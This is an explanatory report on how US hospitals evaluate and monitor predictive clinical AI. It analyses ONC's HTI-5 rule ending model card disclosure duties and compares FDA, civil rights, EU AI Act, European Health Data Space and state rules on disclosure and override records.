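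Some models decline much faster than others. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) found relatively little change between 2016 and 2019 in the performance of a model that the Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. The study still recommends regular audits, and suggests that models may decline faster in places where patients are more varied or care is changing rapidly.

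A sudden disruption can matter more than gradual change. Feng and colleagues (2022) applied a CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm for a fixed version of the model during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a version they continually retrained stayed well calibrated.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study, so any change in performance had to come from the patients, the data or the way people worked. None kept the performance it had shown in testing. Calibration consistently got worse, often before any detectable change in how well a system ranked patients.

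The decline was more closely associated with changes in how the organization collected data than with changes in its patients. Missing inputs and late data were early signs of trouble, while outcome data took longer to arrive because staff had to document the outcomes first. With only four systems, the study can't show how common these patterns are, or that missing data caused the decline.

Even so, the finding suggests an easy first step for hospitals. Each day, an analyst can count how many patients have no recent laboratory result and measure how late results arrive, without waiting for outcomes or correcting for treatment. If a laboratory changed its codes, as happened with amiodarone, a sudden rise in missing values might reveal the problem within a day. These checks can't show that a model is accurate, since a model can be wrong even when its data are complete.

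### How many hospitals evaluate their models

The latest federal data come from the 2024 hospital survey, the source of the 71 percent adoption figure for predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how many hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them on data from their own hospital or health system.

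| Type of evaluation | At least a few models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals said they evaluated none of their models. Most of the rest didn't know, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the models for bias, any results seem unlikely to reach the clinicians who use the models.

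Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models rose from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports 2023 figures of 61 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a separate analysis of the survey, reports 2024 figures close to those of Chang and colleagues.

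Evaluation rates differ widely between hospitals. In 2024, 76 percent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals. The figures for bias were 62 and 31 percent. The accuracy figure was 80 percent for hospitals that used the market-leading EHR company's software and 52 percent for the rest. Size and money probably explain some of these differences, since a large system can pay one team to test a model for all its hospitals.

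The survey shows that hospitals did some evaluation, but not how well they did it. A single accuracy check before launch counts as evaluation, and so does a test at another hospital in the same system. The monitoring question didn't cover how often the hospital checked a model, which measures it used or whether it accounted for the effect of treatment. A hospital that observed a rate of 18 percent where the model had predicted 30 percent, and wrongly blamed the model for the difference, could truthfully answer that it had evaluated the model after launch.

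Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluation, most often a committee for predictive AI (66 percent) or department heads (60 percent). IT staff were named least often (41 percent), although they are often the people who can link the scores, responses and outcomes. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, but only if somebody is assigned to produce the numbers they review.

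Hospitals answered the survey between April and September 2024, before HTI-1's duties began in January 2025, so the results can't show whether disclosure or feedback data led to more evaluation. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked about AI again in its 2026 survey, which could allow a comparison with a period when the duties applied.

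## Why the disclosure duty was removed, and the arguments on each side

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed ending the disclosure and risk management duties, which had applied for just under a year. Nobody could have made that comparison by then. ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026.

ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria but removed only 14 after the comment period. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the changes were less sweeping than ONC first planned. ONC also delayed its decisions on information blocking, the practice of obstructing access to health data, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removed the model card requirement, as proposed.

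### What HTI-5 removes and what it leaves

HTI-5 removes three paragraphs of the decision support criterion and a related upkeep duty elsewhere in the regulation (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The other rows of the table follow the regulatory text at the end of the December 2025 proposal, so the final wording may differ.

| Provision | What it requires until 28 December 2026 | Under HTI-5 |
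|---|---|---|
| 170.315(b)(11)(i) | Advice reaches users while they are working in the software | Unchanged in the proposal |
| (ii)(A) | Chosen users can configure interventions by role | Unchanged in the proposal |
| (ii)(B) | Interventions work on medications, allergies and problems imported from another provider's summary | Removed in the proposal |
| (ii)(C) | Users can give feedback on evidence-based interventions, and chosen users can export it | Kept in the proposal as (ii)(B) |
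| (iii) | Chosen users can activate evidence-based and predictive interventions | Kept in the proposal, with a narrower range of data for predictive tools |
| (iv) | The software supports the source attributes | Removed |
| (v) | Chosen users can open and change the source attributes | Removed |
| (vi) | The developer manages the risks of predictive tools it supplies | Removed |
| 170.402(b)(4) | The developer keeps the attributes and risk practices up to date | Removed |

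ASTP/ONC proposed keeping the feedback duty but moving it from (ii)(C) to (ii)(B), because it planned to delete the existing (ii)(B). The duty almost certainly remains in the final rule, since a federal agency generally has to propose a change and take comments before making it, and ONC never proposed ending the duty. Whether the duty moved to (ii)(B) is less certain. ONC wanted to delete the existing (ii)(B) because it depends on another criterion, for reconciling imported medication lists, that ONC also planned to remove. If the final rule keeps that criterion, the feedback duty may stay at (ii)(C).

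After 28 December, a hospital should still be able to export the fact that a doctor overrode the metformin warning, but the software won't have to show where the kidney threshold came from. The change goes further than reversing HTI-1, because it also ends a requirement, in place since ONC's 2012 rule, that certified software show the source of evidence-based advice. Most of ONC's case for HTI-5 concerns AI, which gives little reason to drop the source requirement for written rules such as the metformin warning.

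The criterion mentions drug interaction and allergy checks separately, which leaves it unclear whether the feedback duty covers them. ASTP/ONC proposed deleting that mention, a small edit that could make override records more complete. It pointed out that the criterion would still cover evidence-based tools that use medications and allergies. A developer could still argue that interaction checks belong only to the separate criterion for them, but the argument would be weaker. If the final rule makes the same deletion, hospitals will have a stronger claim than they do now to interaction alerts in their exports.

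ASTP/ONC also proposed narrowing the function for activating predictive tools. This function currently has to support tools that use any item in the national data standard, and developers complained about having to support inputs that models rarely use, such as phone numbers. The proposal would limit it to the eight kinds of data that apply to evidence-based tools, plus clinical notes and the assessment and plan of treatment. It would still cover a sepsis model that uses vital signs and laboratory results, but might not cover a model that predicts missed appointments from insurance type and past attendance.

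ASTP/ONC had also wanted to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, including those for audit logs. As a fallback, it offered to keep three audit criteria because logs can help investigators find fraud. Pennic reports that the final rule kept the privacy and security requirements, as well as those on usability and quality management. Hospitals can therefore still expect certified software to have an audit log, which they may need to match overrides to patients. The proposal included no fallback for decision support, such as keeping the source attributes for high-risk tools only.

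### Whether anyone reads model cards

ONC's main argument for HTI-5 was that the source attributes go unread. Developers had told the agency that most clinicians lack the time or the technical background to use them during care. ONC added that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one since early 2025. The agency concluded that it had been wrong in HTI-1 to assume that hospitals and clinicians would value the information when deciding whether to adopt or use a tool.

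The developers are probably right about clinicians. A nurse who has just received a sepsis alert needs to check on the patient, and a description of the training data won't help her do that.

But HTI-1's assumption, as ONC restates it, applied to organizations deciding whether to implement a tool as well as to clinicians. In a hospital, the people who buy software, approve models and investigate safety problems usually make that decision. Suppose a hospital with 2,000 clinicians has 30 predictive tools, and only a committee of three reads each model card before the hospital turns the tool on. The cards would inform every decision about which tools clinicians see, even though almost no clinicians had opened one.

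Many clinicians may not have had access to the cards anyway, since each hospital chose who could open them.

ONC included administrators in its statement, so it had considered readers other than clinicians. But its argument was weak because it relied on a lack of public evidence when any was unlikely to exist. Nobody had to count or report how often users opened the attributes, and a study of their first year was unlikely to be ready by December 2025. ONC could have asked developers for counts through the Insights Condition. Instead, the same proposal would cut that reporting duty to a single measure, about apps that retrieve health data.

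ONC cited no measurement of how many people read the cards, so it could reasonably say that it didn't know whether anyone read them, but not conclude that nobody did.

ONC's doubts about the effect of the cards are harder to answer. It had found no public evidence that disclosure had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. The 2024 hospital survey showed that local testing was already common before the duty began, so any increase would be difficult to attribute to model cards. The cards could also lack results from outside testing, which are the most useful, and a hospital is unlikely to drop a model because a field is empty. Supporters of the duty have to explain how such a card would change a decision.

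One possible answer is that a purchasing team that sees no outside testing on a card can ask for some, or run its own test before turning the model on. Gaps in the cards are also as good a reason to improve them as to remove them. ONC could have required results from at least one outside hospital and made the cards public so that researchers could check them.

### What the duty cost and what it might have saved

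According to Pennic, ONC estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year, with a present value of $1.55 billion. Present value is what future savings are worth today. ONC assumed that the savings continue forever and discounted them at 7 percent a year, and $108.1 million divided by 0.07 is roughly $1.55 billion. Both figures cover the whole rule, so neither measures the cost of model cards alone.

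In the proposal, ONC estimated the present value of the savings at $1.53 billion, although the proposal would have removed 20 more criteria than the final rule. Either those 20 criteria cost developers very little, or ONC revised its other estimates between the two rules. If they cost little, most of the savings come from the parts of the proposal that ONC kept, including the removal of the decision support duties.

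In HTI-1, ONC expected disclosure to lead hospitals to choose more accurate tools, and estimated that better sepsis detection alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. ASTP/ONC now says that these benefits are not appearing, and that it has found no research showing that the source attributes improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

As a rough comparison, the first ten years of HTI-5's savings are worth about $760 million at the same 7 percent discount rate. If disclosure would have produced a quarter of the sepsis savings that ONC predicted, ending it would cost about as much over the decade as the entire rule saves.

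The prediction is far from certain because it requires hospitals to read the cards, find a better sepsis model, switch to it, and treat patients sooner as a result. Switching is difficult for a hospital that gets its model from its record software company. The $3 billion was also the top of ONC's estimate. Still, one year is too short to test a ten-year prediction, and assuming no benefit also requires evidence. ASTP/ONC counted developers' savings but didn't put a value on what patients or hospitals might lose, and it said it expected the changes to have no costs.

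ONC also wrote that it didn't expect developers to change their products much once the requirements ended. This is hard to reconcile with the savings, because developers who keep the model cards and continue to update them save only the work of proving compliance. They would save more by stopping, but hospitals would lose the information. ONC's expectation is more believable for functions that hospitals have used for over a decade, such as recording family health history, than for screens that developers introduced in 2025 and say few people use.

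Developers told ONC that the duties were holding back innovation as well as costing money. This is most plausible for small companies. A firm with a single readmission model has to address the same 31 attributes as Epic, with far fewer customers to share the cost. But in its discussion of decision support, ASTP/ONC gave no count of products delayed or abandoned because of the duties.

ONC held the two sides to different standards of evidence. It accepted developers' own accounts of the burden but looked for published research on the benefits. Developers know their costs better than anyone else, but they also gain the most from describing them as high.

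### Different rules for similar tools

Developers of certified software also objected that their competitors were not subject to the same duties. In an April 2025 letter that ASTP/ONC quotes, the developers' trade group called it "simply unacceptable" to impose rigorous requirements on certified software but not on the many other technology companies in the field. ONC acknowledged that limits on its legal authority kept it from treating similar technologies alike.

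The complaint is accurate, but it supports extending the duties to everyone as much as it supports removing them. ONC couldn't extend them itself, though Congress could. HTI-5 makes the rules more equal because neither kind of company has to provide a description.

There is also a case for asking more of record software companies. A flaw in one of Epic's models can affect far more patients than a flaw in a model that a small company has sold to ten hospitals. Record software companies also have an advantage when selling their own models, because hospitals already have the software that runs them.

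Supporters of HTI-5 might add that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for nondiscrimination law. ONC did not make this argument in the proposal's discussion of decision support. It said only that it had worked with other agencies to align their policies.

The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that FDA review would be enough. The FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, but randomized trials supported fewer than 2 percent of those it cleared. The essay argues that HTI-5 weakens oversight while two-thirds of clinicians use AI in their work. Its figures show that the evidence behind many devices is thin, and model cards would at most have made that easier to see.

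### The executive orders

The change of administration also mattered. When ONC issued HTI-1 in January 2024, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity that addressed bias in AI and another, from October 2023, on safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked both on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, which required agencies to review what they had done under the October 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with a policy of strengthening America's global dominance in AI.

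ASTP/ONC gave compliance with the new order as one reason for ending the duties. It acknowledged that it had proposed the source attributes in April 2023, more than six months before the October 2023 order was issued, but said that many of HTI-1's assumptions and objectives matched the October order's goals.

The orders help explain the timing of ONC's action, but they aren't evidence about whether model cards work. A future administration could restore the duties through the same kind of rulemaking, but it would need better evidence than ONC had for either HTI-1 or HTI-5.

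### What the commenters said

The docket for the proposal lists 305 comments, according to a copy of ASTP/ONC's rulemaking record. The comments cover the whole rule, so the total doesn't show how many discussed model cards.

Developers had asked for relief before the proposal, and they were broadly satisfied with the result. On the day the final rule was released, the EHR Association (2026), the trade group behind the April 2025 letter, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that had worried it. The statement doesn't mention decision support, and the group was still evaluating the rule, but it shows that developers hadn't wanted ONC to remove everything it had proposed to remove.

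The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026), which represents professionals who work with health data, was more cautious. It supported the goals of reducing burden and improving data exchange, but warned that removing criteria on privacy, security and AI transparency could create unintended risks. It asked for clearer safeguards and a phased introduction. ONC then kept the privacy and security criteria but not the transparency requirements, which addressed only part of AMIA's concern.

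The California Attorney General's Office (2026) also wrote to ONC about the model card proposal, describing the HTI-1 requirement as a response to the spread of automated decision tools trained on electronic health records. Model cards are useful to state officials because, if a developer has stated in writing which patients a tool is for, an investigator can compare that statement with how the company sold it.

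Some physicians gave their views in a separate health department inquiry about AI. The Society of Hospital Medicine's *Request for Information* response classes tools in health records as high risk if they generate alerts, recommend treatment or rank patients by risk. It puts software that summarizes records or drafts notes in a lower category, as an aid to human judgment. The response isn't about HTI-5, and a tool's risk doesn't prove that disclosure makes it safer. But it suggests that ONC could have compromised by keeping the full list for sepsis alerts and similar tools and dropping it for message routing and billing.

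Nonalgorithmic is more critical of the final rule. It contrasts ONC's decision with records that emerged the same week from Medicare's own AI pilot, to show what checking on AI developers can reveal. The comparison supports outside inspection more strongly than it supports model cards, in which developers describe their own tools.

### What hospitals can still get by contract

HTI-5 ends the federal duty to disclose but doesn't forbid disclosure. A hospital can still ask for the same information when it buys or renews software, and it can use HTI-1's list as its questions. Developers have already answered many of these questions for their current tools, and because they have to keep records of their compliance, they would have trouble claiming that the answers no longer exist.

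The easiest step is to save a dated copy of every model card before 28 December 2026. After that date, a developer may leave the cards in place, stop updating them or remove the screen. A saved copy will become outdated when the developer retrains the model, but it will still show what the developer said about the earlier version.

For the longer term, a contract could provide more than HTI-1 did. A hospital might ask for:

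- the source attributes, with a date and a model version on each entry
- notice before the developer changes a model, along with new test results
- the results of tests at other hospitals, including poor ones
- an export of every score and every response to an alert, which certification has never required for predictive tools
- the right to run a model silently before turning on its alerts, and to switch it off later without a penalty

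A well-drafted contract can also let a hospital withhold payment or claim damages if the developer fails to report a change it promised to report. Under HTI-1, a hospital that found an empty field could complain to the certification body and wait for it to act.

But hospitals differ greatly in what they can demand from developers. No developer wants to lose a 40-hospital system as a customer, and such a system has lawyers and data scientists who know what to ask for. An independent hospital with 25 beds will probably receive the developer's standard contract. It can't credibly threaten to leave, because replacing its record software would cost far more than any model card is worth to it. Some small hospitals get their software through a larger neighboring system and may not even have a contract with the developer.

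Small hospitals also benefit most from the developer's information, because they are less able to test models themselves. A large hospital system that loses its model cards can measure a model's performance on its own patients. A small hospital may have nobody to do that, and even if it did, it might have too few sepsis cases each year to get a reliable answer.

The cost of negotiating disclosure terms is a weaker objection to HTI-5 than the risk that many hospitals won't ask for disclosure, or will ask and get nothing. If each of the 4,058 hospitals in the Medicare program spent 20 hours negotiating, at $100 an hour, the total would be about $8 million, less than a tenth of what ONC expects developers to save in a single year.

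Small hospitals have a few ways to improve their position. Once a developer has prepared a model card for a large customer, it can give the same card to everyone else at almost no cost. A purchasing group that negotiates for hundreds of hospitals could make disclosure a standard term. Hospitals can also share their own test results. A separate certification condition generally bars developers from stopping customers from discussing their experience with certified software, and ASTP/ONC did not list it among the conditions it proposed to change.

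These arrangements are likely to matter more as hospitals buy more tools from outside companies. In the final rule, ASTP/ONC says it wants to rebuild the certification program around FHIR-based connections between systems, including connections that supply patient data to language models. These should make it easier for a hospital to add a sepsis model from a company that has no certificate. The hospital would have had to negotiate for that company's model card even if ONC had kept the duty.

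## What other laws and bodies require

A hospital that can't get model cards or override data by contract can look to other laws, though these will help more with disclosure than with overrides. FDA gives developers a reason to explain their tools, and the European Union will require many of them to. None of these laws expressly requires a record of clinicians' overrides, although the EU's AI Act comes close.

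### FDA's test for decision support

FDA regulates some decision support software as medical devices, but Congress exempted part of it in 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is not a device if its developer intends it to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
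2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health care professional recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition encourages disclosure. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) recommends that the software or its labeling describe the intended users and patients, the required input data, and how the developer built and tested the software. The description should let a doctor judge whether the developer's data represent patients like hers. The software should also flag any missing or unexpected data about the patient she is treating.

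Most of this information overlaps with HTI-1's source attributes, but FDA wants clinicians to have it, while HTI-1 let each hospital decide who could open the attributes. Reporting a missing value also goes further than a model card, because it concerns a single patient's data. FDA's guidance isn't binding, and a developer may satisfy the condition in another way.

In one of FDA's examples, a tool counts as a device only because its developer disclosed too little. The tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and doctors have plenty of time to consider its advice. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but doctors can't find out which information it takes from the chart, how many cases came from each site, or which factors most influenced a recommendation. The developer could presumably avoid regulation by disclosing more, without changing the algorithm.

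Disclosing the basis for a tool's advice can't exempt the tool from FDA device regulation if it is meant for urgent decisions. FDA reasons that clinicians won't have time to review that basis, and that urgency makes them more likely to rely on the tool too much.

The 2026 revision relaxed the third condition. According to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. FDA deleted both statements. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions, FDA now uses "enforcement discretion", meaning it still considers the tool a device but doesn't intend to enforce the device rules.

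For developers this has the same effect as an exemption, except that FDA can withdraw it. Gonzalez and Newberger also point out that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and that risk scores may endanger patients if they aren't properly validated.

### What falls between FDA and certification

FDA lists a warning that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin as exempt, provided the doctor can review its basis. The faulty digoxin alert at Partners HealthCare, which misfired on potassium results entered as words, was similar. FDA wouldn't normally review such an alert before a hospital used it, and certification doesn't test whether a rule works correctly. Following FDA's advice about unexpected values would have helped, though, because the doctor would have seen that the software couldn't read the result.

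From 28 December 2026, certified software will no longer have to show this alert's source. FDA's guidance will partly make up for this, since it recommends that software giving advice on prescription drugs display its sources prominently and that drug interaction alerts link directly to a trusted, current source.

FDA considers a sepsis alarm a device because it produces a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The developer usually has to submit evidence to FDA before selling it. The inclusion of sepsis alarms on FDA's list doesn't mean that a particular developer has done so, but a hospital can check the agency's public databases.

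Even so, neither regime guarantees a record of how nurses respond to the alarm. FDA's guidance doesn't mention recording overrides, and certification requires a feedback function only for evidence-based tools. Separately, 21 CFR Part 803 requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. But if a nurse dismisses a correct alarm and the patient dies, the hospital may consider the death a clinical error rather than a device problem and not report it.

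The widest gap is for predictions about the more distant future. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. FDA is similarly lenient about a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA doesn't say where between these periods it draws the line, so a model that predicts readmission within 30 days could plausibly be on either side.

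From 28 December, a certified developer that supplies such a model will have no disclosure or risk management duties for it under ONC's rules. FDA's recommendations on disclosure still apply, but nobody checks before the sale whether the developer followed them. This gap is a problem for the argument that FDA oversight makes model cards unnecessary.

### Discrimination through decision support

A hospital has duties of its own under 45 CFR 92.210, which bars discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability. It binds the federal health department, the insurance exchanges and organizations that receive federal health funding, which include nearly every hospital. It binds a software developer only if the developer receives such funding.

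eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online version of the regulation, sets out three requirements. The ban itself has applied since 5 July 2024. Hospitals had another 300 days, until 1 May 2025, to start making "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the protected characteristics. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

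The Section 1557 definition covers any tool, "automated or non-automated", that supports clinical decisions, so even a paper flowchart counts. McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* calls the definition intentionally broad but notes that it excludes tools unrelated to clinical decisions. The metformin warning probably has to go on the hospital's list, because it relies on a kidney function estimate that uses the patient's age and sex.

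When the health department's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) issued the rule, it gave patient scheduling as an example of an excluded use. A model that predicts missed appointments therefore falls outside 92.210, though not outside HTI-1. The general ban on discrimination in health programs still applies to it.

According to DLA Piper (2024), OCR intended hospitals to learn from developers' HTI-1 disclosures whether a tool relies on race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. HTI-5 ends those disclosures but leaves hospitals' duty in place. After 28 December, a hospital will have to ask the developer, test the tool itself or rely on a model card it saved earlier.

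Losing model cards may also weaken a hospital's duty to make reasonable efforts against discrimination. OCR said in 2024 that it would judge whether efforts were reasonable partly by the hospital's size and resources, and by what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination. A hospital whose model card lists race as an input can hardly claim that it didn't know the tool used race. If the developer no longer provides a card and doesn't answer questions, a small hospital has a much better excuse for not knowing.

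The rule doesn't require hospitals to record overrides, but the records could help them comply. Suppose clinicians override a sepsis alert for 30 percent of patients who speak English well and 50 percent of patients who need an interpreter. Even if the model is equally accurate for both groups, the hospital may be treating them unequally through its use of the tool. The rule's definition of national origin includes linguistic characteristics, so the hospital would have good reason to read the charts. Without override records that include patient numbers, it probably wouldn't notice the difference.

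In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi vacated parts of the 2024 regulation on 22 October 2025 to the extent that they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The health department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the vacated provisions, which don't include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force.

Enforcement has become less certain, at least for race, color and national origin. On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a rule that ends disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the main law against racial discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy harms one group more than another, regardless of intent. OCR will pursue only intentional discrimination under Title VI, though it will consider statistical disparities as part of the evidence.

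The announcement doesn't mention 92.210, but Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and its means of enforcement, from Title VI. If a sepsis model misses more cases among Black patients and doesn't use race as an input, OCR may now have difficulty acting against the hospital. But a hospital that has never checked whether its tools use race has failed to do something 92.210 requires, regardless of its intentions. The Title VI rule doesn't directly change the separate laws on sex, age and disability discrimination.

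### The EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act places duties on the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider") and the hospital that uses it (the "deployer"). AI software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess it before sale. Under current EU device rules, that includes most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists some stand-alone uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

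The metformin warning is probably outside the EU AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover systems that only apply rules written by people. A sepsis model trained on patient data would fall within that definition.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device could arguably fall under either date, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier one.

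Device makers had hoped for more than a delay, but the industry group MedTech Europe reported in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that medical technologies would remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. White & Case notes that the European Commission may now limit the Act's application where sector-specific law already contains equivalent AI requirements, so some of the overlap could disappear before 2028.

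Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to give the hospital instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and required human oversight. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular patient groups and the data used to train and test it. These requirements are close to HTI-1's list for predictive tools, but they will apply to any company that sells such a system in the EU, whether or not it makes health record software. An American hospital could ask a developer for the instructions it gives its European customers.

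**Logging.** Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after sale and check how it operates in use. For a sepsis model, it would make sense to log each score, its time and the model version. These records would provide much of the trace that US certification has never required.

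But the Act doesn't list the events that a clinical system must log. It does so only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where logs must identify the people who verified each result. Legislators therefore knew how to require a record of human review and chose not to require one for clinical tools. A developer could still conclude that its system can't support proper monitoring unless it logs clinicians' responses, and a regulator might well agree.

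Both the developer and the hospital must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a safety review. If a doctor overrides an alert on 3 March and a committee reviews it in October, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the log.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires hospitals using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the systems according to their instructions. Under these rules, a sepsis system that starts antibiotics must let a doctor intervene, but it might not have to record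 the override.

### Access logs in the European Health Data Space

The EU is also introducing common requirements for health record software. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) created the European Health Data Space, a framework for sharing health records across the EU. Every record system must include two standard components, one for exchanging data and one for logging, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*.

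Under Annex II of the regulation, the logging component must record at least the following each time someone opens a patient's data:

- the healthcare provider or other party that accessed the data
- the individual who did so
- the categories of data
- the date and time
- where the data came from

The European logging requirement resembles the security audit log in certified US software. If Dr. Rivera worked in Lyon instead of Chicago, the log would record that she opened a patient's laboratory results at 9:12, but it wouldn't have to record the metformin warning that appeared two minutes later or her override. "Where the data came from" means the origin of the health data, such as another hospital, not the source of a recommendation.

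The software must also include tools for reviewing and analyzing the logs, or support outside software that does this. An analyst could use them to check whether a doctor had opened the latest kidney result before overriding the warning, if the hospital recorded the override outside the logs.

HL7 Europe's *EHDS Annex II* notes that these requirements extend, with suitable adjustments, to medical devices and AI systems whose makers claim they work with health record systems. A company that sells a sepsis model for use with such a system could therefore have to meet both these logging requirements and the AI Act's. The regulation took effect on 26 March 2025, but its requirements for record systems start on 26 March 2029 for systems that handle patient summaries and prescriptions, and on 26 March 2031 for those that handle images, laboratory results and discharge reports.

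### State laws and accreditation

US state laws on clinical AI mostly concern what patients are told. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's clinical information that a hospital or doctor's office writes with generative AI. Each message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider reads and reviews it first.

Two Texas laws require health care providers to disclose their use of AI. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis must tell their patients and review the records the AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health care services or treatment, generally no later than the day the treatment begins.

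A patient in Texas may therefore know that AI contributed to her diagnosis without learning who developed it or how accurate it is. These laws also don't require doctors to record when they disagree with the AI, which could make the review requirements hard to enforce. If a doctor approves a draft without changes, nobody can easily tell whether he read it carefully.

Accreditation guidance recommends that hospitals do more, but it is voluntary. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The guidance encourages hospitals to set up AI governance, assess tools for risk and bias, and keep monitoring them after launch. It also suggests that hospitals report AI safety problems confidentially to independent organizations.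 These reports could reveal a fault that occurs only a few times at each hospital, but the guidance doesn't set a standard format for override records.

CHAI designed its own model card template to fit HTI-1's requirements. Once HTI-5 takes effect, a hospital could ask every developer to complete it, including those with no certified products. Using one template would also make tools easier to compare. The Joint Commission could do the most to spread the practice by making monitoring or disclosure a condition of accreditation, because few hospitals would risk losing their accreditation.

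### The regimes compared

| Regime | Whom it binds | Tools it reaches | Disclosure of sources | Record of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONC certification from 28 December 2026 | Certified developers | Evidence-based and predictive tools in certified software | No | Software must support feedback on evidence-based tools, but clinicians don't have to give it |
| FDA, exempt tools | Developers that want the exemption | Decision support for non-urgent use whose basis a clinician can review | Yes, in effect, as a condition of exemption | No |
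| FDA, regulated tools | Device manufacturers, with some reporting duties for hospitals | Sepsis alarms, image analysis and other device software | Labeling for users | No |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals and others with federal health funding, the health department, insurance exchanges | Any tool that supports clinical decisions, including paper ones | No, but hospitals must try to find out whether a tool uses protected characteristics | No |
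| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Developers and hospitals | High-risk AI, including most AI that informs diagnosis or treatment | Yes, to the hospital | Event logs required, but the Act doesn't say that they must include overrides |
| European Health Data Space, in stages from 26 March 2029 | Makers of health record systems | Record systems, plus devices and AI that claim to work with them | Only the origin of health data | No, only access to data |
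| California and Texas laws | Clinicians and health facilities | AI-written patient messages (California); AI in diagnosis or treatment (Texas) | Only the fact that AI was used | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | AI tools that hospitals use | Encouraged | No standard record |
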